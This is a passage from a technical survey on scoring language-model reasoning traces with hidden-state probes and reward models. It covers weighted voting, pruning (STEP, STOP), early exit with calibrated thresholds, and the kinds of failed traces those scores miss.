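| Mistral 7B | 27.8% | 39.2% | 38.2% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.5% | 19.2% | 20.6% | 79.7% |
| Phi-1.5 | 21.7% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 84.3% |

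Taking the answer from the single highest-scoring branch works much worse than taking the answer that the most branches reach. Summing the branches' scores for each answer beat this plain voting in 11 of 12 combinations of model and arithmetic dataset, by 1.2 to 2.4 points, so the classifier adds only a little at this stage.

The classifier matters far more while the tree is growing. When Wang and Xu used activations from the three least informative layers instead of the three most informative ones, Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 38.2% to 13.8%. Their classifier was trained on correct step-by-step solutions contrasted with answers given directly, so it did not learn to tell right reasoning from wrong. The base models they tested often answer without showing any work, and Mistral improved from 11.9% to 26.2% when the prompt told it to think step by step. Much of ThoughtProbe's gain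 probably comes from finding the branches in which the model reasons at all.

With Phi-1.5, accuracy levelled off once the tree was about four branches wide. As the tree grew deeper, accuracy peaked at three or four rounds and then declined.

### Scores as votes

Weighted voting is a safer way to use a noisy score. It adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total, so a single overrated solution rarely decides the result. Piotrowski and colleagues compared the methods on four sets of mathematics problems, using LiLaVe's scores for up to 16 solutions by Llama 3.1 8B. Weighted voting did best at every number of samples. Its lead over ordinary voting was largest on MATH. The lead was slight on problems generated from GSM8K templates, and it shrank there as the number of samples grew.

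Best-of-N did worse than weighted voting throughout, and with more samples it also fell behind ordinary voting. Piotrowski and colleagues suspect that wrong solutions with high scores caused this. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), which trains a small add-on to the generating model, reports the same pattern. With the same compute for generation, choosing the top-scoring trace was more than ten points less accurate than weighted voting.

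The score can also determine which solutions are counted in a vote. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, which removes much of the prompt's influence. It averages these differences over 10,000 correct traces and ranks new traces by their distance from the average. The method applies only to finished traces.

They ranked 64 solutions per problem for three models on two years of the AIME competition and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The top-ranked solution did better than a vote among all 64 in four of the nine combinations of model and test, equally well in two and worse in three. A vote among the top 16 did better than the full vote in seven combinations and equally well in two. The largest gain was from 56.7% to 70.0%, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but that is a difference of only four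 problems on a 30-problem AIME test.

CLUE barely matched majority voting or fell short of it on two models trained only to imitate written solutions. Liang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which penalises wrong answers, separates correct and incorrect reasoning more clearly in the hidden states. In support of this, they fed one imitation-trained model's solutions through a model trained with reinforcement learning and ranked them by the second model's hidden states. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 80.0%, compared with 76.7% for majority voting, a difference of one problem. This method also requires a full extra pass through the second model to score each solution.

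### How the gains change with more samples

Yu and colleagues give the most detailed results on the effect of the number of samples. Their method, TrajSelector, chose among Qwen3-8B's solutions to 260 problems from six contests. A single attempt averaged 46.6% accuracy.

| Samples | Majority voting | Best reward model | TrajSelector | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.7% | 48.7% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
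| 10 | 46.1% | 49.1% | 53.3% | 62.3% |
| 16 | 53.1% | 52.7% | 55.8% | 68.2% |
| 32 | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.8% | 70.2% |
| 48 | 57.5% | 56.7% | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| 64 | 61.3% | 58.8% | 63.5% | 74.9% |

(The last column follows from the number of problems solved in each contest. The paper's printed averages for 16 and 32 samples do not match those numbers.)

TrajSelector continues to improve up to 64 samples, so false positives do not cancel the gains from extra samples in this range. But its lead over voting is smallest at 64, where it solves 150 of the 260 problems and voting solves 144. It falls short of a perfect selector by 3.6 points with five samples and by 11.3 with 64. With other generating models, the lead over voting at 32 samples is also modest, at 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B and about two for Qwen3-14B. For Qwen3-14B, we recomputed the average from the contest results, because the average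 printed in the paper does not match them and would make the lead 7.6 points.

For shorter solutions, Ni and colleagues found that best-of-N with ReProbe did better on GSM8K and ScienceQA as N rose from 1 to 10. LiLaVe lost its advantage over voting within 16 samples. The difference between LiLaVe and TrajSelector could come from the scorer's size, the amount of training data or the problems, and none of the experiments here varies only one of these. One probe's curve is a poor basis for choosing N for another probe.

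### Choosing the number of samples

A score can also determine how many solutions to sample, provided that it is well calibrated. If a continuation succeeds with probability p, the number of samples needed to get at least one correct solution with probability C is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, use this formula to give harder problems more samples. For p = 0.3 and C = 0.95, it gives nine. A reward model that overestimates p as 0.6 would call for only four, and the real chance of a correct solution among them is 76%. The formula also assumes a perfect selector, so in practice even nine would be too few.

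Park and colleagues found that process reward models overestimate success, especially with weaker models and on hard problems unlike their training data. They retrain the reward model's output layer to predict several quantiles of the success probability instead of a single value. Using a low quantile, such as the value that the true probability exceeds 90% of the time, makes a hard problem less likely to get too few samples. The same adjustment should work for a probe, given enough rollouts to measure success rates.

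Piotrowski and colleagues use a simpler rule. The model writes one solution, and if LiLaVe's score is above a threshold, the system returns it. Otherwise the model writes n more, and the system takes a majority vote. If 30% of problems fall below the threshold and n is 16, the model writes an average of 1 + 0.3 × 16 = 5.8 solutions per problem. On linear equations and the GSM8K-style problems, this rule was more accurate than ordinary voting with the same total number of samples, across a wide range of totals.

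They also tried asking the model to correct its answer only when the score was low. Correcting every answer reduced accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, because the model made many correct solutions wrong. Correcting only low-scoring answers raised accuracy substantially on linear equations and on a harder version of the GSM8K-style problems, and slightly on the other two sets. The best threshold ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 depending on the dataset. These values come from the same results that show the gains, so a threshold chosen in advance on other problems would probably do somewhat worse.

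## Stopping weak paths and ending finished ones

Scores can save computation while a model is still reasoning. *Pruning* abandons a trace that looks likely to fail, and *early exit* ends a trace that already contains an answer worth returning. Pruning usually compares several attempts at the same problem, so the scores only need to rank them well. Early exit needs calibrated scores because it usually involves a single trace.

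### The cost of a mistake

Pruning a trace that would have succeeded often does no harm. If 40 of 64 traces would reach the correct answer, the majority vote will still be correct after losing a few of them. The mistake matters more on a hard problem. If only three of the 64 would reach the correct answer and the system keeps eight at random, it loses all three about two-thirds of the time. Keeping a trace that will fail uses tokens and adds a wrong vote.

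With early exit, there are no other traces to fall back on. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives the example of a word problem about two people's ages, which Qwen3-32B solved in 1,060 tokens of reasoning. When asked for trial answers along the way, the model gave 112 after 256 tokens, 119 after 384, and the correct answer, 109, from 512 onwards. Stopping early loses nothing if the model's final answer would be wrong anyway, but here stopping at 256 tokens would have lost a question that the model eventually got right. Running to the end took about twice as many tokens as necessary.

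A system can also stop a trace because the problem looks hopeless. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) treats this as a separate action, in which the system returns no answer and passes the problem to a fallback.

### How STEP prunes

STEP is the pruning system that Liang and colleagues introduced in *Hidden States as Early Signals* in January 2026. It works as follows:

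1. The model starts 64 traces for the same problem in parallel.
2. Whenever a trace reaches a blank line, a two-layer network scores the last-layer hidden state at that token.
3. The score of the trace is the mean of its step scores so far.
4. Whenever the GPU's memory is full, the software deletes the trace with the lowest mean.
5. Once no trace is still running, the surviving traces vote on the answer, each with its mean score as its weight.

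Memory fills up because the software keeps a *KV cache*, which stores intermediate results of the attention calculation for every token so that the model does not have to recompute them. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the cache takes up about 147 kilobytes per token. The GPU in these experiments had 96 gigabytes of memory, which left room for roughly half a million tokens after loading the model. With 64 traces, memory is full when each trace has about 7,500 tokens, but traces on the hardest contest averaged more than 30,000. When memory is full, ordinary software pauses some traces, discards their caches, and rebuilds the caches after other traces finish.

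Liang and colleagues tested three reasoning models: Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus. For each model, they trained a scorer on copied final labels, as described earlier, using 10,000 traces on problems from the 2012 to 2023 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournaments (HMMT). The test sets were AIME 2025, HMMT 2024 and 2025, GPQA, the code test EquiBench and the logic test DivLogicEval.

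They also tested how well the scorer ranked unfinished traces, using 256 traces per question from the 4-billion-parameter model. They paired correct and incorrect traces for the same question and compared their mean scores over the first part of each trace. The scorer ranked the pairs more accurately than token confidence did, and its accuracy improved as it covered more of the trace.

Trace length might explain this result, though question difficulty cannot. The test cut each trace at a percentage of its final length. Incorrect traces tend to be longer, so they were cut at later token positions, and a probe that detects position could use this difference to tell them from correct ones. Position would help little when STEP is pruning, because traces that started together have about the same length at any moment.

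### Where STEP's gains come from

The main competing method in these tests is DeepConf, which uses token probabilities instead of a probe. It first completes 16 traces and finds the confidence level that only the top 10% reach. It then starts another 48 traces, stops any that fall below this level, and takes a vote weighted by confidence. The table gives accuracy and average time per problem for some of the combinations.

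| Model and test | Majority voting | DeepConf | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7% (1,430 s) | 90.0% (933 s) | 88.3% (675 s) |
| Qwen 4B, EquiBench | 70.4% (237 s) | 71.5% (324 s) | 74.0% (214 s) |
| DeepSeek 8B, HMMT | 62.9% (2,891 s) | 64.2% (1,666 s) | 66.3% (1,061 s) |
| DeepSeek 8B, GPQA | 67.1% (484 s) | 68.7% (409 s) | 68.2% (378 s) |
| Phi-4 14B, HMMT | 65.9% (2,467 s) | 66.3% (1,647 s) | 67.1% (637 s) |

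Liang and colleagues report that, compared with majority voting over 64 traces, STEP raises accuracy by 0.4 to 7.5 points and cuts latency by 45% to 70% on average. That latency range matches the three models' averages on AIME, the two HMMT contests and GPQA. Over all six tests, the average reductions work out to about 33%, 39% and 60% for the three models. For the two smaller models, latency fell by only 8% to 22% on GPQA, EquiBench and DivLogicEval. Traces on these tests are shorter, so memory fills up less often and STEP prunes less.

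DeepConf was more accurate than STEP on AIME with the 4-billion-parameter model and on GPQA with the 8-billion-parameter one. The AIME gap is small, about two answers in 120 if the scores average four runs of 30 problems. STEP was faster in all 15 combinations of model and test (counting the two HMMT contests as one test), but DeepConf generated fewer tokens in 13 of them, so someone who pays by the token might prefer it.

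STEP is faster mainly because it eliminates the memory queue. In one profile of the 8-billion-parameter model on HMMT 2025, majority voting spent 1,526 seconds waiting for memory and 1,256 seconds generating text. STEP spent no time waiting and 1,024 seconds generating, so eliminating the queue accounts for 87% of the time saved. Deleting random traces whenever memory filled up would also have eliminated the queue, but Liang and colleagues' tables don't include this control. The speedup would be smaller on hardware with more memory.

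The accuracy gains appear to come from the weighted vote, not from pruning. In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues kept all 64 traces and changed only the weights. For the 4-billion-parameter model on HMMT 2025, accuracy was 65.0% with equal votes, 67.5% with weights from a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, and 71.7% with weights from STEP's scorer. The scorer beat the reward model in all six combinations of model and test, and this 4.2-point lead was the largest. However, the scorer had the advantage of being trained on traces from the same model.

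With pruning, STEP's accuracy in the same case was 70.0%. In five of the six combinations, STEP with pruning was slightly less accurate than the weighted vote over all the traces, and in the sixth it was equal. Pruning saves time, and the weighting raises accuracy by more than pruning lowers it. Pruning earlier may not lower accuracy much further. When Liang and colleagues varied the share of GPU memory available between 50% and 90%, accuracy with 32 traces ranged from 68.3% to 73.3%, with no steady trend.

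### Pruning after 2,048 tokens

*Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (Bi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents STOP, a method that pauses 64 traces after 2,048 tokens and continues only the eight with the highest scores. STOP appends a few special tokens to each trace and runs them through the model with an adapter, a small set of trained changes to the model's weights. A linear classifier then scores the trace from the hidden state at the last special token. The adapter is active only for these tokens, so it does not affect the reasoning. The training labels are success rates from 32 rollouts per prefix.

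Keeping eight traces at random would leave the average accuracy unchanged, so any increase means the score can distinguish between attempts at the same problem. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 75.4% and the number of tokens fell by 72%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 30.1% to 37.9%. The gains on GPQA were larger, ranging from 6 to 15 points across four models. However, GPT-OSS-20B's GPQA traces average about 4,300 tokens, so the model has written nearly half of a typical trace by the time of pruning, and some of the gain may come from checking answers it has already stated.

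Without the adapter, a linear classifier on the hidden state was barely better than random pruning. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the eight remaining traces averaged 31.7% accuracy on AIME 2024 and 34.0% on GPQA, compared with 30.1% and 33.1% for all 64. In the same experiment, the adapter raised the accuracy of the remaining traces to 36.7% and 41.7%. The linear classifier's weak result fits Bulut's finding that simple probes on early tokens provide little information about which attempt at a problem will succeed. Using the result of a single rollout per prefix as the label, instead of the success rate, lowered accuracy by only about one point on each test, so the labels mattered less than the adapter.

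Bi and colleagues also give a formula for the share of traces to keep, γ:

1/γ = 11,700 × C^0.46 × P^0.40 / L^4.55

C is the total token budget, P is the length at which pruning happens and L is the typical length of a trace, all in units of 1,024 tokens. With a budget of 158,000 tokens, pruning at 2,048 tokens and traces of 8,650 tokens, the formula gives about 10% as the share of traces to keep. With a budget of 275,000 tokens, pruning at about 3,000 and traces of 12,000, it gives about 30%. The formula was fitted to one model on two benchmarks, so the very large exponent on L is estimated from just two typical lengths and may not hold for other models or benchmarks.

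### Ending a trace at a confident answer

Zhang and colleagues tested early exit by applying their probe to each intermediate answer in a trace and returning the first one that scored above a threshold. They ran the experiment on MATH with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Threshold | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 88.6% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
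| 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

The 24% saving came with a 0.4-point drop in accuracy, or about two problems, although the paper describes it as having no loss. With a threshold of 0.8, accuracy fell to 87.4%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave only about 82.5% for a similar number of tokens, so the probe clearly helped.

The experiment cut finished traces, in which another language model had already located the answers. A live system would have to detect the answers itself, which could reduce the savings.

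### What the threshold trades

Let p be the probability that the current answer is correct, and q the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. Stopping changes the expected accuracy by p − q. If p is 0.85, q is 0.88 and continuing takes another 2,000 tokens, then continuing on 100 such problems yields three more correct answers on average and uses 200,000 tokens. Each extra correct answer requires about 67,000 tokens, and the user has to decide whether it is worth that many.

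A threshold on the probe's score uses only p. On a problem that the model cannot solve, p and q may both be 0.05. Stopping would then not reduce accuracy, but the score never reaches the threshold, so the trace runs to its limit.

A threshold can also fail at each new answer. Suppose the probe scores 5% of wrong answers above the threshold. If these errors are independent, a trace that contains seven wrong answers before the right one will stop too early 30% of the time, and one that contains 11 will do so 43% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' test data, traces had about seven intermediate answers per problem on MATH and 11 on AIME, so harder problems offer more chances to stop at a wrong answer.

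Poor calibration makes the problem worse. As the earlier Bayes correction showed, a probe trained on MATH can give scores far too high on AIME. By the same calculation, a threshold of 0.85 would accept answers with as little as a 19% chance of being right, and ensuring at least an 85% chance would require a threshold of about 0.993. Zhang and colleagues tested early exit only on the kind of problem the probe was trained on, so their 24% saving is weak evidence about what early exit would save on harder problems.

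### Detecting a settled answer

Another approach is to predict whether the model has reached the answer it will eventually give, right or wrong. Stopping there loses little, because further reasoning would end in the same answer. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev et al., 2026) trains a predictor to do this without an answer key. Another language model reads each finished trace and marks where the final answer first appears. The predictor consists of a copy of the reasoning model's last layer and a small output layer. It makes a prediction at every token, and reasoning stops when most of the last ten predictions are positive.

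Nagle and colleagues tested four models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and code. The predictor shortened the reasoning by 14% to 55% on average, depending on the dataset. On a set of MATH problems, Qwen3-8B's average response time fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds, even though the predictor slowed generation by 11%. On unfamiliar problems, the predictor often stopped later, which saves less computation but is safer than stopping too early. When they trained it only on code and tested it on GPQA, it shortened the reasoning by only 4%.

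A linear probe may be enough to detect when a model has committed to an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses one to stop reasoning at that point. On every dataset outside the probe's training data, cutting traces at a fixed percentage of their length lost more accuracy than using the probe, with the largest gap on AIME 2025.

For multiple-choice questions, a probe can also supply the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, the probe predicts which option is correct, and the system stops when the probe's confidence reaches 95%. On MMLU, this preserved 97% of the original performance and saved 68% of the tokens. Many MMLU questions need little reasoning, so the saving would probably be smaller on harder tests.

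### Setting the threshold from a target error rate

Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, let the user choose an acceptable error rate and then find the threshold from labelled problems. They use two thresholds. The system returns the current answer if the score rises above the upper one, and gives up if the score falls below the lower one. The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens:

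λ(t) = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c(t − sB)))

In this formula, t is the number of tokens so far, B is the token limit, and l and u are the lowest and highest values of the threshold. c controls how quickly the threshold rises, and s controls how soon. With B = 10,000, l = 0, u = 0.9, c = 0.001 and s = 0.5, a trace needs a score above 0.04 to continue at 2,000 tokens, 0.45 at 5,000 and 0.86 at 8,000.

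The lower threshold helps most when many of the problems are too hard for the model. When half or fewer of the problems were solvable, it saved many tokens at similar accuracy, because traces on the unsolvable ones would otherwise have run to the limit. It added little when three quarters were solvable.

With only 50 labelled problems, a threshold that just met the target error rate on those problems often exceeded it on new ones. Wang and colleagues therefore add a safety margin that depends on the number of labelled problems, which kept the error rate on new problems below the target. Their method can also choose between signals. For Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, it consistently chose a hidden-state probe over token confidence and token count, although this probe had also been trained on AIME.

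Dong and colleagues limit the share of questions that full reasoning gets right but early exit gets wrong. Suppose the limit is 5%. A rule that makes this error on exactly 5% of questions would make no such errors on n labelled questions with probability 0.95^n. To be 95% confident that a rule meets the limit, this probability must be at most 0.05, which requires at least 59 labelled questions even if the rule makes no such errors on them.

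They compared three ways of stopping Qwen3-8B under this limit. One gives every question the same token budget. Another applies a linear probe to the hidden states. The last repeatedly prompts the model for a trial answer and combines features such as the model's confidence in that answer and whether the answer has changed. The table gives the share of tokens saved.

| Stopping rule | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
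|---|---|---|
| Same token budget for every question | 13.7% | 31.1% |
| Hidden-state probe | 14.1% | 18.9% |
| Trial answers | 25.2% | 26.0% |

The probe is no better than a fixed budget on MATH-500 and clearly worse on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The probe is weak, with an AUROC of 0.69 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, and a more accurate one might do better. The fixed budget does well on MMLU-Pro partly because the model gets 24% of the questions wrong even with full reasoning, so cutting those traces short doesn't reduce accuracy. Savings measured against unlimited reasoning can therefore overstate what a probe adds.

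Thresholds also need recalibrating when the problems change. Dong and colleagues set fixed budgets and trial-answer thresholds on one benchmark and used them on another. Each method exceeded the 5% loss limit in 18 of 44 pairs of benchmarks. With settings from GSM8K, both methods lost more than 21% of the questions on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the average loss below 5% in every pair. They did not test the hidden-state probe this way, but nothing suggests that it would avoid the problem.

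A system's answers do not reveal these losses, because the model never writes the answer it would have reached with more reasoning. To measure them, the operator has to let the model finish its reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers.

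## Which failures the scores miss

AUROC treats all wrong traces alike, so it can't be used to tell whether a probe detects one kind of failure and overlooks another. The difference matters because the best response depends on the kind of failure. If the model cannot solve the problem, further attempts waste tokens. If one bad step caused the failure, the system could go back to just before that step. If the model could still have reached the right answer from the end of the trace, sampling again from there may be enough. Subhnil and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on these differences, having sorted wrong traces by what happens when the model continues from them.

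### Three kinds of wrong trace

The traces come from two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, working on hard mathematics problems. Subhnil and colleagues divided every trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. For each wrong trace, they ran rollouts from about 60% of its steps, usually eight per prefix and sometimes 16. The *best reachable value* is the highest continuation value V_t, as estimated from these rollouts, at the current step or any later step of the same trace:

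V\*_t = max(V_t, V_(t+1), …, V_T)

This number can only fall or stay level as the trace goes on. A wrong trace is a *capability gap* if V\* is at or below 0.1 before the model writes anything. If V\* starts above 0.1 and later drops to 0.1 or less, the step where it drops is the *unrecoverable step*, which Subhnil and colleagues call the PIT step. If V\* stays above 0.1 to the end, the trace is a *near miss*. The table gives an invented example of each, with the number of successes in eight rollouts.

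| Trace | Problem only | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Capability gap |
| B | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Unrecoverable step at step 6 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | Near miss |

In trace B, all eight rollouts fail from step 2, but three succeed from step 4, so the model could still recover after step 2. An older rule would pick step 2 because it is the first step with the lowest success rate. On the real traces, the two rules agreed on only 15% of the smaller model's unrecoverable steps and 13% of the larger model's.

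With a success-rate threshold of 0.1, a prefix counts as recoverable if one of eight rollouts succeeds (0.125), but not if one of 16 does (0.06). *Self-Explore* (2024), which looked for unrecoverable steps to build training data, used a stricter test, counting a step as unrecoverable only if every rollout from it failed.

### High scores for wrong traces

The main probe, a small transformer trained on copied final labels, has an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for the text classifier. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to credit the hidden states only if the probe led by at least 0.05. Its lead of about 0.035 is statistically clear but below that threshold. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04, so the probe contributes some information that those features lack.

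They then counted a wrong trace as missed if its final score was 0.5 or higher. The shares in the table are calculated from the counts they report.

| Type | Share of wrong traces, 4B | Share, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Unrecoverable step | 39% | 38% | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The high miss rates are partly due to the cut-off. Only 17% of the 8-billion-parameter model's traces are wrong, so a probe that used only this base rate would score every trace at 0.83 and miss all the wrong ones. A higher cut-off would miss fewer wrong traces but raise more false alarms. The difference in miss rates between the types is more informative. It can exist even though the probe is well calibrated, because calibration concerns only averages.

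The probe misses far more traces with an unrecoverable step than near misses. A perfect estimate of the continuation value would show the opposite pattern, because at the last tested prefix, traces with an unrecoverable step have a measured value of at most 0.1 and near misses have a higher one. Although the probe's scores are right on average, they are badly wrong for many of the traces that the model has almost no chance of saving.

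Other differences between the traces account for much of this gap. Subhnil and colleagues fitted a statistical model that controls for trace length, answer position, problem difficulty and the best reachable value at the start. For the larger language model, the gap in miss rates fell from 35 percentage points to 12.5, still above the 8 points they set as the smallest effect worth reporting. For the smaller one, it fell from 22 points to 3.7. Grouping the larger model's traces by that starting value alone left gaps of 34 to 39 points, so the reduction must come mainly from the other three variables.

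The probe may be detecting whether the model has settled on an answer. Nearly all continuations fail after an unrecoverable step, perhaps because the model has settled on a wrong answer, whereas continuations from a near miss can still succeed or fail. This explanation would fit the earlier experiments by Lu and Tran, in which some probes tracked the model's own judgement of an answer instead of its correctness. Subhnil and colleagues did not test it.

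In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in token probabilities. In what they call *committed failure*, the model adopts a wrong approach early, and its uncertainty over the first part of the trace predicts failure better than its uncertainty over the whole trace. In *persistent uncertainty*, the prediction keeps improving as more of the trace is included, right to the end. Their predictions held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and dataset, but they classified whole combinations, not single traces. A committed model tends to give the same wrong answer each time, so majority voting would miss these failures too.

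### A probe with the opposite ranking

Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same hidden states. Like the first probe, it learned from final labels on correct traces, but it learned from rollout success rates on wrong ones. Between a random trace with an unrecoverable step and a random near miss, the first probe gives the trace with the unrecoverable step the higher final score 76% of the time for the larger model and 67% for the smaller. The second probe does so 40% of the time for the larger model and 36% for the smaller.

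It is tempting to attribute the reversal to the labels, but the two probes differ in other ways:

| | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on wrong traces | 0 at every step | Success rate at each tested prefix |
| Steps visible to the probe at each position | Current and earlier | All |
| Weight of each step | Equal | By number of rollouts on wrong traces |
| Passes through the training data | Up to 20, with early stopping | Exactly 8 |

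Each probe also had its own set of test traces. The researchers did not train the first design on the second set of labels, which would have isolated the labels' effect. The labels are still the most likely cause, because training on them leads the second probe to give near misses higher values at the end of a trace. The difference in visible steps should matter less there, since both probes can then use the whole trace.

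The second probe's ranking is only modestly better than chance, and its AUROC for correct against wrong traces is about 0.025 lower than the first probe's. The probe trained to predict success rates using only wrong traces that were recoverable at the start did much better. At the last tested prefix, it separated near misses from traces with an unrecoverable step with an AUROC of 0.91. However, it was trained on the same kind of success rates that define these two types of trace, and Subhnil and colleagues did not run a text baseline for this comparison.

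None of this helps to separate capability gaps from traces with an unrecoverable step, and the first probe misses both at almost the same rate. The distinction matters because a fresh attempt can still succeed when the first one failed through an unrecoverable step. To tell the two apart, the team trained a classifier on the features of a *transcoder*, a network that approximates one of the model's MLP layers with a very large set of features, few of which are active at once. For the larger model, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best of twelve baselines that don't use internal activations and 0.65 for the same classifier on ordinary hidden states. For the smaller model, the three figures were 0.67, 0.62 and 0.58.

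The classifier's lead over the baseline barely meets the 0.05 margin for the larger model and falls slightly short of it for the smaller one. The classifier also works only on finished traces known to be wrong. An AUROC of 0.72 is a weak basis for giving up on a problem.

### Locating the unrecoverable step

If a probe could locate the unrecoverable step, a system could return to the prefix before it and try again. Unrecoverable steps usually come late. The median is 70% of the way through the trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger, so a rule that uses only the length of the trace is already a reasonable guess:

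predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

The rule predicts a step from L, the number of steps, and f, a constant fitted to other traces. With f = 0.75 and L = 21, it predicts step 15. A prediction counts as a hit if it falls within two steps of the right one.

The most direct test used a probe trained to locate the unrecoverable step. It reads the complete trace and gives each step a probability, and it also learns to predict the type of failure. Subhnil and colleagues trained it five times under each of two settings, which differ in whether rare types get extra weight in the failure-type part of the training.

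| Training target | Model | Test traces | Probe | Length rule | Runs that beat the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the step | 4B | 2,289 | 45–46% | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
| Location, tested on separate rollouts | 4B | 818 | 42.9% | 44.6% | 0 of 5 |
| Success rates | 8B | About 2,850 per run | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |

The average of the five location probes beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 5.0) with extra weight on rare types. With equal weights, it led by 1.7 points (interval −0.7 to 4.0). These intervals overlap so much that the weighting may make no difference. The results suggest that the hidden states provide a little information beyond trace length, but too little for any single probe to beat the rule.

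The ordinary step score gives hardly any warning either. For the larger model, the main probe's score is 0.035 lower at the unrecoverable step than at the trace's other steps, but the difference is only 0.005 when the comparison is limited to steps at a similar position. For the smaller model, there is no detectable difference at similar positions. A system that flags sudden drops in the score would therefore usually miss the unrecoverable step. One reason may be that the best reachable value is often already low, so it can cross the threshold without falling much.

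Subhnil and colleagues simulated a version of the binary search described earlier. It came within two steps of the right location for 80.4% of traces, using an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace. This shows that a search can skip many prefixes and still reproduce the label. The search seems to do much better than the probes, but the comparison isn't fair because the search used the same stored rollout success rates that define the right location. A fair comparison would need a search that runs new rollouts.

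### What depends on steps not yet written

A probe that reads an unfinished trace faces a further obstacle, because the definition of the unrecoverable step depends on steps the model has not yet generated. Suppose a prefix has a continuation value of 0.5, and the next step is equally likely to raise the value to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1, where it stays until the model answers. If the value rises, the best reachable value at the current prefix is 0.9. If it falls, the best reachable value is 0.5, because the maximum includes the current prefix.

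Among the traces that end wrong, one in ten took the good step and the other nine took the bad one. The prefix is the same in all of them, so no probe can distinguish the two groups from the prefix. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54, although the correct value is always either 0.9 or 0.5.

Proposition 2 in the paper by Subhnil and colleagues states this in general. For any prediction f computed from the prefix s_t, the average squared error is

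E[(V\*_t − f)²] = E[Var(V\*_t | s_t)] + E[(E[V\*_t | s_t] − f)²]

A better probe can shrink only the second term. The first term is the variation that remains among wrong traces with the same prefix, which is 0.0144 in the example. Exact prediction is possible only when this variation is zero. The same limit applies to predicting the location of the unrecoverable step, and neither different labels nor a larger probe can remove it.

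The proposition does not apply to the continuation value V_t, which depends only on the prefix, so it does not limit pruning by an estimate of V_t. The location probes read complete traces, so the proposition does not explain their poor results either. Subhnil and colleagues did not measure how large the variation is in practice, and it can be zero even when success is uncertain. For example, if the current prefix and every later one had a value of 0.5 until the model sampled its answer, the best reachable value would certainly be 0.5.

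### How reliable are the labels?

With so few rollouts, chance has a large influence on the labels. Suppose that after a fatal error the model still has a 1% chance of success, and that the researchers test ten later prefixes with eight independent rollouts each. The chance of at least one success among the 80 rollouts is

1 − 0.99^80 ≈ 55%

A single lucky rollout puts its prefix above the threshold, which moves the unrecoverable step later or, at the last tested prefix, turns the trace into a near miss. Subhnil and colleagues retested some prefixes, many of them near the boundary, with 16 rollouts, which should remove some of these errors. But labels based on 16 rollouts agreed with those from a more thorough set only 75% of the time, and labels based on eight agreed 64% of the time. This noise limits the score that any probe could reach, and the researchers consider it the main weakness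 of their localisation result.

What counts as "unrecoverable" also depends on the limit of 4,096 tokens per rollout. Bulut had two small models attempt MATH problems from scratch with different token limits. Among problems that the models did not solve almost immediately, the share that Ministral-3 3B could solve rose from 45% with 4,096 tokens to 79% with 8,192. For Gemma-4 E4B, the share stayed at 10% to 12% at every limit from 1,024 tokens up. Some capability gaps may therefore be problems that the model could solve with more tokens. The definition of a capability gap reduces this risk by requiring the trace's later prefixes to fail too, since these usually have less work left.

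Bulut's results also cast doubt on a sharp line between recoverable and unrecoverable prefixes. He took 148 prefixes for which one to three of four rollouts had succeeded, and ran four more rollouts from each. About a third still had three to five successes across all eight rollouts.

Because of the indexing problem described earlier, the probes read each step up to 512 tokens before its end, a distance that can be longer than a whole step. Subhnil and colleagues did not repeat the experiments with corrected positions, so a probe that reads the right tokens might find the unrecoverable step more often. The results are also limited in scope, since all of the traces come from Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems.

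### The first invalid step is a different target

*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) reports much better results for locating errors, but its method looks for the first incorrect step, which the model may still correct later.

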